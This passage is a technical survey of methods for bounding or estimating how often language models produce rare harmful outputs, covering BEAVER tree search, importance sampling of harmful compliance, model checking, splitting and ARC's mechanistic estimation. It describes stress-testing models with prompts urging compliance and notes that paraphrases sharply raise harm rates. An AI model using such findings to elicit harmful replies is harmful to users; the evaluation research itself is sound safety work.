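The number of forward passes has a simple upper limit. An output can begin with only one prefix of any given length, so the probabilities of all prefixes of that length add up to at most 1. Fewer than 1/ε of them can therefore have a probability above ε. If outputs have at most L tokens, the incomplete prefixes have lengths from 0 to L − 1, so BEAVER needs fewer than

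L/ε

forward passes. For L = 32 and ε = 0.001, that is fewer than 32,000, whatever the size of the model or its vocabulary.

This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because reaching the tolerance doesn't guarantee narrow bounds. Suppose a model makes 32 fair binary choices. A prefix of t tokens has probability 1/2ᵗ, which is above 0.001 as long as t is at most 9. BEAVER explores all of these prefixes, which takes

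1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

forward passes. It then stops with 1,024 unresolved leaves, each with a probability just below 0.001. It has not tested a single complete output, so the bounds are still 0 and 1. The model built from a formula with 32 variables begins with exactly these choices, so the search reveals nothing about how many assignments satisfy the formula.

A different search order wouldn't help much. One forward pass can complete at most two outputs, with a combined probability of 1/2³¹, so a million passes can resolve at most 0.05 per cent of the total probability.

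If a search tests only complete outputs and discards no tokens, then when it reaches tolerance ε it has tested exactly the complete outputs whose probability is above ε. The width of the final bounds therefore equals the probability that a randomly sampled output has a probability of at most ε. A verifier can estimate the width before starting the search by sampling a few hundred outputs and computing each one's probability. If 90 per cent of them have a probability of at most ε, the bounds will be about 0.9 apart.

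Under this rule, longer and more varied outputs are harder to search. The surprisal of a token with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, and its average is the entropy. An output has a probability above 0.001 only if the surprisals of its tokens add up to less than about 10 bits. The search can therefore follow a typical output for about 100 tokens if they average 0.1 bits each, but for only about 10 tokens if they average 1 bit. A typical reply of 500 tokens at 0.5 bits each has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷⁶, far below any feasible tolerance.

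### Results on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxicity, using their own tests. For each test, they drew 300 prompts that combine a request with text urging the model to comply. They call a prompt risky if the bounds prove that the probability of a bad reply is above 10 per cent, safe if the bounds prove that it isn't, and open otherwise. For comparison, they ran a sampling verifier, which adds up the probabilities of distinct sampled replies, with the same limit on forward passes.

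| | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest reply, in tokens | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Tolerance ε | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Budget of forward passes per prompt | 500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Limit L/ε | 1,600 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Mean passes, BEAVER | 19 | 1,139 | 538 |
| Mean passes, sampling | 250 | about 1,700 | about 2,400 |
| Mean width of BEAVER's bounds | 0.004 to 0.043, depending on the model | 0.25 for Qwen3-4B | 0.22 to 0.39, depending on the model |

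The email task was easy because the models usually answered with one of a few addresses. For each model, BEAVER certified between 145 and 162 of the 300 prompts as risky. The sampling verifier's counts differed from BEAVER's by at most one, but it took 13 times as many forward passes because it kept drawing the same addresses.

On the other tasks, BEAVER also certified more prompts. The table shows the numbers of risky, safe and open prompts, in that order.

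| Model | Code, BEAVER | Code, sampling | Toxicity, BEAVER | Toxicity, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 85 / 32 / 183 | 54 / 142 / 104 | 158 open |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 95 / 31 / 174 | 281 / 1 / 18 | 52 / 0 / 248 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 80 / 13 / 207 | 262 / 0 / 38 | 32 / 0 / 268 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 95 / 29 / 176 | 93 / 74 / 133 | 4 / 64 / 232 |
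| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 130 / 21 / 149 | 279 / 1 / 20 | 34 / 0 / 266 |

The difference is largest for toxicity, where BEAVER tests the text after every token. When an opening is toxic, BEAVER can count all of its continuations as toxic, whereas the sampling verifier has to find them one by one. For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER bounded the average probability of a toxic reply between 0.68 and 0.97, while the sampling verifier bounded it between 0.05 and 0.98.

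Each prompt took about two minutes for code or toxicity, with 32 prompts running at once on one graphics processor (two processors for the 70B model). For toxicity, the Detoxify classifier took 73 per cent of that time.

Even with replies this short, between 40 and 54 per cent of the code prompts remained undecided for each model. The threshold is also high, since a prompt counts as safe if up to 10 per cent of the replies are bad, which would be far too many for most products.

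Wadhwa and colleagues measured how much a smaller tolerance helps by running Qwen3-4B with a budget large enough for every search to finish:

| Tolerance ε | Code: mean passes | Code: width | Code: open | Toxicity: mean passes | Toxicity: width | Toxicity: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 176 | 82 | 0.268 | 118 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 143 | 561 | 0.224 | 103 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 99 | 4,068 | 0.178 | 95 |

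Dividing the tolerance by ten requires five to seven times as many passes, and for toxicity it narrows the bounds by only about 0.045. If that trend continued, narrowing them to a width of 0.05 would take about a million passes per prompt.

Reducing the variety of the replies works much better. Many deployed models sample at a lower temperature and only from the most probable tokens. For Qwen3-4B, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of at most 20 candidate tokens that cover 80 per cent of the probability reduced the average width of the bounds from 0.248 to 0.011 on code and from 0.224 to 0.036 on toxicity. The number of open prompts fell from 144 to 9 on code and from 104 to 21 on toxicity, and each search took only about 300 passes. These bounds apply only to a model run with the same settings.

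Variety in wording can also prevent BEAVER from certifying harmless behaviour. For models that reason before they answer, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and then searched the tree of possible answers. In 301 cases, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking decided in its reasoning to refuse a request for toxic text. BEAVER certified the answer as risky in nine of these cases and as safe in only one. Nearly all the others remained undecided because a refusal can be worded in many ways, each with a probability below ε.

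### Searching only for harmful replies

Nazeri and colleagues use a similar tree but compute only a lower bound on the probability of harm. They assume that a harmful prefix stays harmful whatever follows, so they can add up the probabilities of all the harmful prefixes they find. The search can use any heuristic, because the bound is still valid even if a bad heuristic makes it weaker.

Their heuristic uses the model's internal vectors. It subtracts the average vector of 64 harmless example replies from the average vector of 64 harmful ones. The search then favours probable prefixes whose vectors point in the resulting direction. At each step it considers only the 10 or 20 most probable next tokens.

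This kind of search can find harm that is too rare for ordinary sampling. For one dangerous request to Llama 3.2 3B at a temperature of 1, a search with a budget of 1,000 tokens proved that the probability of a harmful reply is at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. If a million people sent that request every day, the model would give a harmful reply at least once every two or three days on average. Sampling with the same budget found no harmful replies and gave a lower bound of zero. This is a weak comparison, though, because sampling's reported upper limit of 0.052 implies that the budget allowed only about 70 sampled replies.

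The true probability could be anywhere between these two limits, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Some of the other lower bounds are too small to matter in practice. For Microsoft's Phi-4, they ranged from about 10⁻¹⁴ at temperature 1 to 10⁻³⁴ at 0.4, and at 0.2 the search found nothing.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' search on 50 code prompts and 50 toxicity prompts, using roughly equal budgets. For Qwen3-4B, BEAVER certified 19 code prompts and 8 toxicity prompts as risky, while the search certified 12 and 6. For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER certified 18 code prompts and 47 toxicity prompts as risky, while the search certified 13 and 20. The search can't certify any prompt as safe, because it gives no upper bound on harm.

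This comparison favours BEAVER because the test is whether harm has a probability above 10 per cent. Steering the search should help most when harm is much rarer. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER leaves nearly everything below that probability unexplored, so it would usually miss a harmful reply with a probability of 10⁻⁷. The optimality theorem concerns only the number of passes needed to reach a tolerance, so it doesn't show which method is better at finding rare harm.

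### Model checkers and truncated trees

Model checkers are programs that determine whether a system with a finite number of states meets a formal specification. To apply them to a language model, one can turn the tree into a Markov chain with one state for each prefix. The full chain would be far too large, so a program has to cut off the less probable branches.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMCHECKER, a tool that searches the tree of outputs. At each step, it keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α or it has kept k tokens. It assigns the remaining probability to a separate state where the text ends. The user writes a query in a logic that can express conditions such as "eventually" and "always", and the model checker Storm computes the probability that the query holds.

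In one experiment, Gross and colleagues examined how Mistral-7B continues "The player won because", with α = 0.8 and k = 15. Continuations of only five tokens gave a chain of about 255,000 states, which took more than six hours to build and another seven to check. They calculated a probability of 0.0365 that the text leans towards male terms.

This result is exact for the truncated chain but only a lower bound for the model itself, because any of the branches that LLMCHECKER cut off might also have the property. If the tool keeps exactly 80 per cent of the probability at each step, only 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, remains after five tokens, and the true probability could be as high as 0.71. After 32 tokens, even a tool that keeps 90 per cent at each step retains only about 3 per cent of the probability.

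The model checker doesn't make the sum any easier to compute either, because every prefix has its own state. Its advantage is that users can write complicated queries without programming a new test for each one.

Spieker and colleagues unroll the small GPT-2 model that plans manufacturing processes into a chain. They cut off tokens with a probability below 0.005, prefixes with a probability below 0.0001, and anything longer than 20 tokens. They check the chain with a program called PRISM, and prove that a property's true probability in the original model lies between the chain's result and that result plus the probability they cut off.

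The width of these bounds depends heavily on how well the model has learned its task. For a model trained on 1 per cent of the data, the average chain had 934 states and an average of 86 per cent of the probability was unresolved. For one trained on 70 per cent, the average chain had 18 states and 2.6 per cent was unresolved, so the model completes a valid plan with an average probability of at least 0.974.

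Spieker and colleagues also checked whether the plans put the manufacturing steps in the right order. When the model was trained on 10 per cent of the data, the bounds proved that the order would be right with a probability of at least 0.9 for only a quarter of the parts. With 30 per cent of the data, they proved this for 97 per cent of the parts. The chain contained no wrongly ordered plans, but with less training data too much probability was unresolved to rule them out, so the low figure doesn't mean that the weaker model often gets the order wrong.

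The program can narrow the bounds by going back to explore the most probable branches it cut off. Five rounds of this reduced the median unresolved probability from 0.048 to 0.035 for the model trained on 30 per cent of the data. For the model trained on 1 per cent, it fell only from 0.929 to 0.919, because that model spreads its probability over many unlikely branches.

The method was much slower on a model that writes chemical formulas and has 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. The chains had 13,150 states on average, and each prompt took about nine minutes. For 110 of the 200 prompts, the chain contained no chemically valid molecule. The model might still write one in a branch that the program cut off, or after more than 20 tokens.

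## Can very rare outputs be estimated without waiting for them?

Estimating a failure's probability p by counting failures takes on the order of 1/p outputs. Other estimators often need far fewer because they also use next-token probabilities, a second model that fails more often, or the network's internal values. But they lack counting's guarantee on the size of the error, so an estimate can be far too low even when it looks accurate from everything the verifier has seen.

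### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from a different distribution Q, the proposal, in which bad outputs are more common. It then corrects for the change with weights:

P(E) = Σ Q(x) · P(x)/Q(x), summed over all outputs x in E.

The verifier draws N outputs from Q, adds up the weights P(x)/Q(x) of the bad ones and divides by N. As long as Q can produce every bad output that P can, this estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average.

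The best proposal distribution for importance sampling is the model's own distribution restricted to bad outputs. Every weight then equals P(E), the probability of a bad output, so a single draw gives the exact answer. But sampling from this distribution token by token requires knowing, at every step, the probability that the output will be bad given the tokens so far, which is the same kind of probability we were trying to estimate.

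A poor proposal can be worse than ordinary sampling. Suppose a model has two kinds of bad reply, A with probability 10⁻⁶ and B with probability 10⁻⁵, so P(E) is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The proposal produces A in half of its draws and B in one in a million. Out of 1,000 draws, about 500 are A, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and B almost certainly doesn't appear. The estimate is then about 10⁻⁶, which is 11 times too low, but the error calculated from the spread of the weights is only 3 per cent. If the 1,000 draws are repeated many times, B appears in about one run in a thousand. Its weight is 10, so the estimate in that run jumps to 0.01, about 900 times too high.

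Long outputs make this worse, because a weight is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose the model makes 200 fair binary choices, and the proposal makes them with probabilities 0.65 and 0.35. The average squared weight is 0.25/0.65 + 0.25/0.35 = 1.099 for one choice and 1.099²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁸, for all 200. Even for an event certain to happen, the verifier would need about that many draws to bring the typical error down to 100 per cent of the true value.

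One safeguard is to draw a fraction α of the outputs from the original model. Q(x) is then at least α · P(x), so no weight exceeds 1/α. For a rare event, N draws are at worst about as accurate as αN ordinary samples.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often five open chat models comply with harmful requests. Their proposal distribution is a version of each model altered to comply more readily. To control the weights, they blend in the original model's next-token probabilities and can return to the original model after the opening of the reply, which makes all later ratios equal 1. Blending at every token limits the weights less tightly than drawing some whole replies from the original, because it applies the limit of 1/α to each token's ratio instead of to the product of the ratios.

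For most of the 313 requests, 1,000 weighted draws agreed with 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, weighted sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 draws were enough for probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. Rates this low are easy to miss when checking only the greedy reply. Llama-3.1-8B's greedy reply was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests, but 10,000 samples included at least one harmful reply for 74 per cent of them. The rates also depend heavily on wording. For one request to Phi-4, the worst of 25 innocent paraphrases raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from 9 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19.

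The smallest estimates, some as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², remain unchecked. Harmful replies rarely appear in 10,000 samples if their probability is much below 10⁻⁴, and the comparison left out requests whose samples contained no harmful reply.

If an importance sampling estimate is unbiased and never negative, then by Markov's inequality it has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 20 times the true probability. Dividing it by 20 therefore gives a lower bound with 95 per cent confidence, however bad the proposal distribution is. There is no matching upper bound, so the method can show that a model is risky but can't show in the same way that it is safe.

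### Combining search and sampling

For some properties, the next-token probabilities provide a good proposal directly. Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, consider questions such as how likely a token a is to appear for the first time at step 3. Their proposal follows the model but removes the tokens that the question rules out at each step and rescales the rest. The weight is the product of the probabilities that remained:

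(1 − P(a)) · (1 − P(a | x₁)) · P(a | x₁x₂).

This method uses the blocking shortcut from constrained generation and adds weights to correct the distortion. Every draw has the property, so none is wasted. If *a* has a probability of about one in a million after every opening, a few draws give an accurate answer. But if *a* is likely after one rare opening and almost impossible after all others, the draws will usually miss that opening, and the method does little better than counting.

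Boyd and colleagues also combine sampling with beam search, which extends only the most probable prefixes at each step. The search finds a set B of probable outputs with the property, and the verifier adds up their probabilities exactly. Importance sampling then estimates the remainder:

P(E) = Σ P(x) over x in B + Σ P(x) over x in E but not in B.

The first sum alone is a valid lower bound. The hybrid had a lower median error than either search or sampling alone in tests of predictions 3 to 11 steps ahead on product reviews, app use, online courses and Shakespeare's text.

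Beam search did badly when the model spread its probability over many continuations, which also makes BEAVER's bounds wide. For GPT-2 at four steps ahead, beam search had a median relative error of 82 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for importance sampling. Importance sampling's advantage over ordinary sampling shrank as the number of steps grew.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo builds a set of outputs in parallel. After each token, it copies the promising partial outputs and drops the others. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method to properties that a test can check only once the output is complete. It uses a "twist" function ψ to score each partial output by how likely it is to lead to the property.

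1. Extend each of K prefixes by one token drawn from a proposal Q.
2. Give each new prefix the weight P(token | prefix)/Q(token | prefix) · ψ(new prefix)/ψ(old prefix). The twist of the empty prefix is 1, and at the last step the test itself replaces ψ(new prefix), with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. Draw K prefixes from the population, with repetition, in proportion to their weights, and continue from these.
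4. At the end, multiply the average weights of all the steps. The product is the estimate of P(E).

For example, suppose a model writes 20 fair bits. The probability that all of them are 1 is 2⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻⁶. To estimate it, let the proposal be the model itself, and let ψ be 1 for a prefix without zeros and 0 for any other. With 1,000 prefixes, about half survive each step, so each average is close to 1/2 and the product of the averages is close to 2⁻²⁰. The typical error is 14 per cent, and the estimate takes 20,000 forward passes. With the same number of passes, ordinary sampling draws 1,000 outputs and has about a one in a thousand chance of producing the all-ones output.

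The estimate is unbiased for any twist. The ideal twist is P(E | prefix), the probability that the finished output will have the property. Combined with the best proposal, it makes all the weights at each step equal and the estimate exact. Since this twist is itself an event probability, Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to approximate it. Training requires outputs with the property, or approximate ones drawn with the current twist, and these are hard to get when the failure is very rare. A bad twist drops the prefixes that would have led to the failure, so the estimate is usually too low.

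Zhao and colleagues also derive lower and upper bounds on log P(E). The logarithm of the estimate, averaged over many runs, is at most log P(E), which gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, the verifier starts each run with an exact sample from the model's distribution over outputs with the property, and keeps that sample throughout the run. The average logarithm is then at least log P(E). But for a rare failure, finding such a sample by rejection sampling takes about 1/P(E) attempts.

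*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach that works with finished texts, biasing the sampling of completions towards rare values of a chosen quantity. According to Angell and colleagues, the paper's experiments measure the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, so it is unclear how well the method would work for safety failures.

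### Splitting

Multilevel splitting writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. It requires a score s that measures how close an outcome is to failure, where failure means that s reaches τ. For thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = τ,

P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

If every factor is 1/2, thirty of them multiply to a probability of about 10⁻⁹. A program can start with 1,000 random outcomes and set the first threshold at their median score. It discards the lower half, copies the upper half, and changes the copies in small random steps that keep their scores above the threshold. It then repeats this with a higher threshold. If the steps make the copies fully independent, the estimate after thirty rounds has a typical error of 17 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need about 36 billion outcomes for the same accuracy.

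Splitting works only if the score rises gradually on the way to failure. For the model that leaks an address only after one 40-bit password, all wrong passwords have the same score, even nearly correct ones, so the thresholds can't guide the search. Splitting is then no better than guessing at random.

### Random inputs and greedy decoding

In the password example, the randomness is in the input. Wu and Hilton (2024) study this case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* and call it low-probability estimation. The input comes from a known distribution, the model decodes greedily, and the task is to estimate the probability that the next token is a given target token. Even with greedy decoding, finding this probability can be a counting problem, because the input can be a random assignment of values to a formula's variables and the model can output whether that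 assignment satisfies the formula.

Wu and Hilton used small transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions with independent tokens, such as random hexadecimal characters or Python code ending in a colon. The target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs.

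Two of the methods use importance sampling and follow gradients to find inputs that make the target output more likely. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), doesn't need to find any input that produces the target.

1. Run the model on n random inputs. For each, record the activation vector from which the last matrix computes the logits.
2. Rescale the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated. Split each vector into a part a along one direction, chosen for the target token, and a remainder b.
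3. Combine every a with every b, and compute the fraction of the n² combinations that produce the target token.

With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and sorting the a parts makes it quick to count the successful ones. The method assumes that a and b are independent, but the rescaling ensures only that they are uncorrelated. Suppose a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and b is always the absolute value of a. The two are uncorrelated, and a = 1 never occurs with b = 0, but recombining them gives this pair a probability of 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9.

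Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, which did better than the best constant guess. Wu and Hilton still see a use for methods like QLD because searching for inputs that produce a rare output can be hopeless. For example, if a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but treating the hash as random gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that output.

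This is a reasonable guess, but it can be wrong for a particular hash function. If the inputs are 256-bit strings and the function behaves like a random one, about 37 per cent of all hash values never occur. The guess is worse for a pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed and a 256-bit output. There, 2⁻²⁵⁶ is too high for almost every string, and at least 2¹²⁸ times too low for every string that can occur.

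### Splitting inside the network

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to activation vectors like those in QLD. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the vectors from random inputs. They score each vector by the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target has the highest logit when the score reaches zero. Vectors, unlike text, can be changed in small random steps, and scoring one requires running only the model's final operations.

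The fitted distribution still treats the rescaled coordinates as independent. Splitting estimates the tail of this distribution, which may differ from the tail of the real one. Some of the vectors that splitting reaches may not correspond to any text.

Parulekar and Liu used Wu and Hilton's models, distributions and range of target probabilities. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD tended to overestimate. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

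Which method ranks first depends on the penalty for underestimates. Wu and Hilton score an estimate p̂ of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and only 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. Suppose one method's estimates are five times too low on half of the tokens and five times too high on the rest, while a second method's are always ten times too high. The first method is closer to the truth on every token, but its average loss is 1.6, compared with 1.4 for the second.

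The same reversal occurred in the experiments. Splitting beat QLD at all three model sizes under squared error of the logarithm, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. QLD won under the Itakura–Saito loss because that loss penalizes its overestimates only lightly. Overestimating may be the safer mistake when someone is deciding whether to release a model, but it can waste effort when they are choosing which of many possible failures to investigate.

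The Itakura–Saito loss is also infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton avoid this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a real verifier wouldn't have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. At the symmetric setting of this loss, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model.

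The reference values are noisy. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a standard error of about 48 per cent. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence that doesn't certify a model as safe.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to use a network's structure to estimate the probability of rare failures. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Let M be a network with parameters θ that takes a context c and a random input x and returns a number, such as 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise. The goal is to estimate μ(c), the average of M(c, x) over x.

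The principle states that every architecture has an estimator G with the following property. For all parameters θ there is an advice string π, whose length is at most proportional to that of θ, such that for every ε > 0:

1. G(θ, π, c, ε) takes time O(T/ε²), where T is the time for one run of the network.
2. Averaged over random contexts, its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output: E_c[(G − μ(c))²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].
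3. G is "mechanistic".

Ordinary sampling with 1/ε² runs meets the first two conditions without any advice, so the only new part of the principle is the third condition, which ARC has not formally defined. Informally, a mechanistic estimator never relies on the assumption that inputs it hasn't examined behave like those it has. Suppose the known structure suggests an average of 0, but we examine 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs and all of them return 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ unless the advice explains why other inputs would also return 1. Without a formal definition, nobody can prove or refute the principle as a whole, but we can check whether a particular algorithm meets the first two conditions.

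Mechanistic estimators typically start by assuming independence and then correct for known structure. In the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃), each clause is true with probability 3/4, so the first estimate is 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. The correct value is 1/2, because the clauses share x₁, and either value of x₁ makes one clause true and leaves the other true with probability 1/2. Advice given to the estimator could identify the shared variable.

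Matching sampling would not by itself help with rare events. If a failure has probability p in every context, condition 2 allows a squared error of about ε²p, so when p is below about ε², an estimator can meet this condition by always answering zero. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do far better on highly structured ones. For example, if a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability 10⁻⁶, about 3 million samples are enough to estimate its probability as 10⁻¹⁸, whereas counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

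### How advice and averaging avoid the hardness results

The principle doesn't directly contradict worst-case hardness, partly because it allows as much error as sampling does, so the estimator never has to distinguish a tiny probability from zero in polynomial time. The principle also requires only that good advice exist, so if the parameters encode a hard formula, the advice can contain facts about that formula that would take exponential time to find.

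Without contexts, the advice could contain the answer, and the principle would be trivial. A 1,000-bit context allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible questions, far too many for the advice to include an answer to each. But a context can also contain a hard formula, and the advice can't help with it because it has to be the same for every context. ARC therefore requires accuracy only on average over contexts, so the estimator may fail on a few hard ones.

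Problems that are hard on average don't refute the principle either. One example is a pseudorandom generator, with the string y as the context and the seed as the random input. An estimator that answers zero for every y is accurate enough, unless ε is so small that the estimator has time to try every seed.

Using the principle in practice requires finding the advice. In the "train and explain" version, ARC conjectures that for every training procedure, a second procedure can produce suitable advice in about the same time, using the same random choices. The error condition in this version also averages over training runs.

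A June 2026 overview by one of ARC's researchers explains why this procedure would need to track the network during training. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be obfuscated so thoroughly that no efficient algorithm can learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were obfuscated this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. Tracking the structure as it forms during training might avoid the problem, but nobody has shown that it does. The researcher acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

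The principle also doesn't require the estimator to check the advice. ARC considers this acceptable because the guarantee covers advice from a specified procedure. A verifier who gets the advice from an untrusted developer would have no such protection against a false explanation.

### Results for wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that is more efficient than sampling for wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. An MLP is a plain feed-forward network without attention. The method estimates the network's average output over inputs drawn from a Gaussian (normal) distribution, without running the network on any input.

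The average output of a network with one hidden layer is easy to compute. If a ReLU neuron has weights w and its inputs are independent standard Gaussians, their weighted sum is Gaussian with standard deviation |w|, the length of the weight vector. The neuron's average output is then exactly |w|/√(2π), or about 0.4|w|. The network's average output is a weighted sum of these averages.

In deeper networks, the values are no longer exactly Gaussian. The algorithm tracks their means, covariances and higher cumulants up to some order K, updating them layer by layer. The higher cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many weakly related terms, so these cumulants are small, and the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ for width n.

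Sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². If ε² is at most about 1/n², the best algorithm takes time of order n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, and the error is averaged over random weights.

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks of width 256. In networks with two hidden layers, their best methods were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

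Researchers estimated how often a value in the last layer of a random network exceeds 3, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would take. The typical relative error was below 30 per cent even for probabilities around 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are a hundred times too small for that many samples to measure. The method beat all the alternatives down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. These results are averages over random networks, so they don't bound the error for any particular one. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised the code for the hardware.

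Neither the theorems nor the experiments cover trained transformers. Training can make particular high-order cumulants large, and the algorithm would then need to be told which ones to track. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than the ordinary method. They suggest this may be because the guarantees don't extend to partly trained networks. The Gaussian inputs are also much simpler than real prompts, whose distribution has no known exact formula.

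Text generation adds a further difficulty because a language model reuses its weights for every token it writes. ARC expects recurrent networks, which also apply the same weights repeatedly, to be much harder than MLPs because this repetition allows complicated structure to arise even when the weights are random.

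## How hard is it to check that two models have the same outputs?

A program can decide in polynomial time whether two weighted automata give every output the same probability, but computing the distance between their output distributions is #P-hard. For large language models, a verifier can estimate this distance to within an additive error, and the amount of work this takes depends heavily on whether the next-token probabilities are visible.

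After a model has passed its tests, its developer may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, or switch to faster software, and then want to check that the outputs are still the same. A customer may want to check that a cheap provider runs the model it advertises.

### Deciding whether two automata are equal

Two weighted automata with n₁ and n₂ states can be combined into one with n₁ + n₂ states by running them side by side and multiplying the second one's initial weights by −1. The combined automaton gives each string the first automaton's weight minus the second's, so the original two are equivalent exactly when it gives every string weight zero.

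A program has to check only a few of the infinitely many strings. *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* (Kiefer, 2020) gives a short proof. After a prefix w, the row vector v = λ · A(w) determines the weight of every string that starts with w, and the weight of w itself is v · μ.

1. Keep the initial vector λ.
2. Multiply each kept vector by A(x) for every token x. Keep the result only if it is not a linear combination of the vectors already kept.
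3. When this produces nothing new, multiply each kept vector by μ. The automata are equivalent exactly when all the results are zero.

Step 2 can safely discard linear combinations because they remain linear combinations after multiplication by further matrices. At most n₁ + n₂ vectors can be linearly independent, so the algorithm soon stops.

For example, suppose the first automaton has one state, writes a or b with probability 0.4 each, and stops with probability 0.2. The second has two states with the same probabilities, and switches between them whenever it writes a. The initial vector of the combined automaton is (1, −1, 0). After a it is (0.4, 0, −0.4), and every other prefix gives a multiple of one of these two vectors. The products of these vectors with μ = (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) are both zero, so the automata give every string the same probability. If the second automaton's second state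 stopped with probability 0.1 instead, the second product would be 0.04, and the automata would give the string "a" different probabilities.

The algorithm takes on the order of V(n₁ + n₂)³ arithmetic operations for automata with n₁ and n₂ states and a vocabulary of V tokens. For two hidden Markov models (HMMs) with 1,000 states each and 50,000 tokens, that is about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the automata differ, they give different outputs on some string of at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 tokens. Kiefer traces the method to a 1961 paper by Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, which contains the ideas for a polynomial-time algorithm but does not state one. Wen-Guey Tzeng published an explicit algorithm in 1992.

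No such shortcut exists for autoregressive models in general, unless P = NP. The model built from a formula φ, which stops early after a satisfying assignment, and a second model that always writes a filler instead of stopping early give every output the same probability exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. Deciding whether two models are equal is therefore coNP-hard. With a cap on length, it is coNP-complete, because a single output with different probabilities under the two models proves that they differ. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that, without a cap, deciding whether two transformers with unique-hard attention accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete.

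### Measuring how much two automata differ

The total variation distance between two models P and Q can be written as a maximum over events or as a sum over outputs:

d(P, Q) = max |P(W) − Q(W)| over all events W = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The maximum is reached when W contains exactly the outputs that P makes more probable than Q does.

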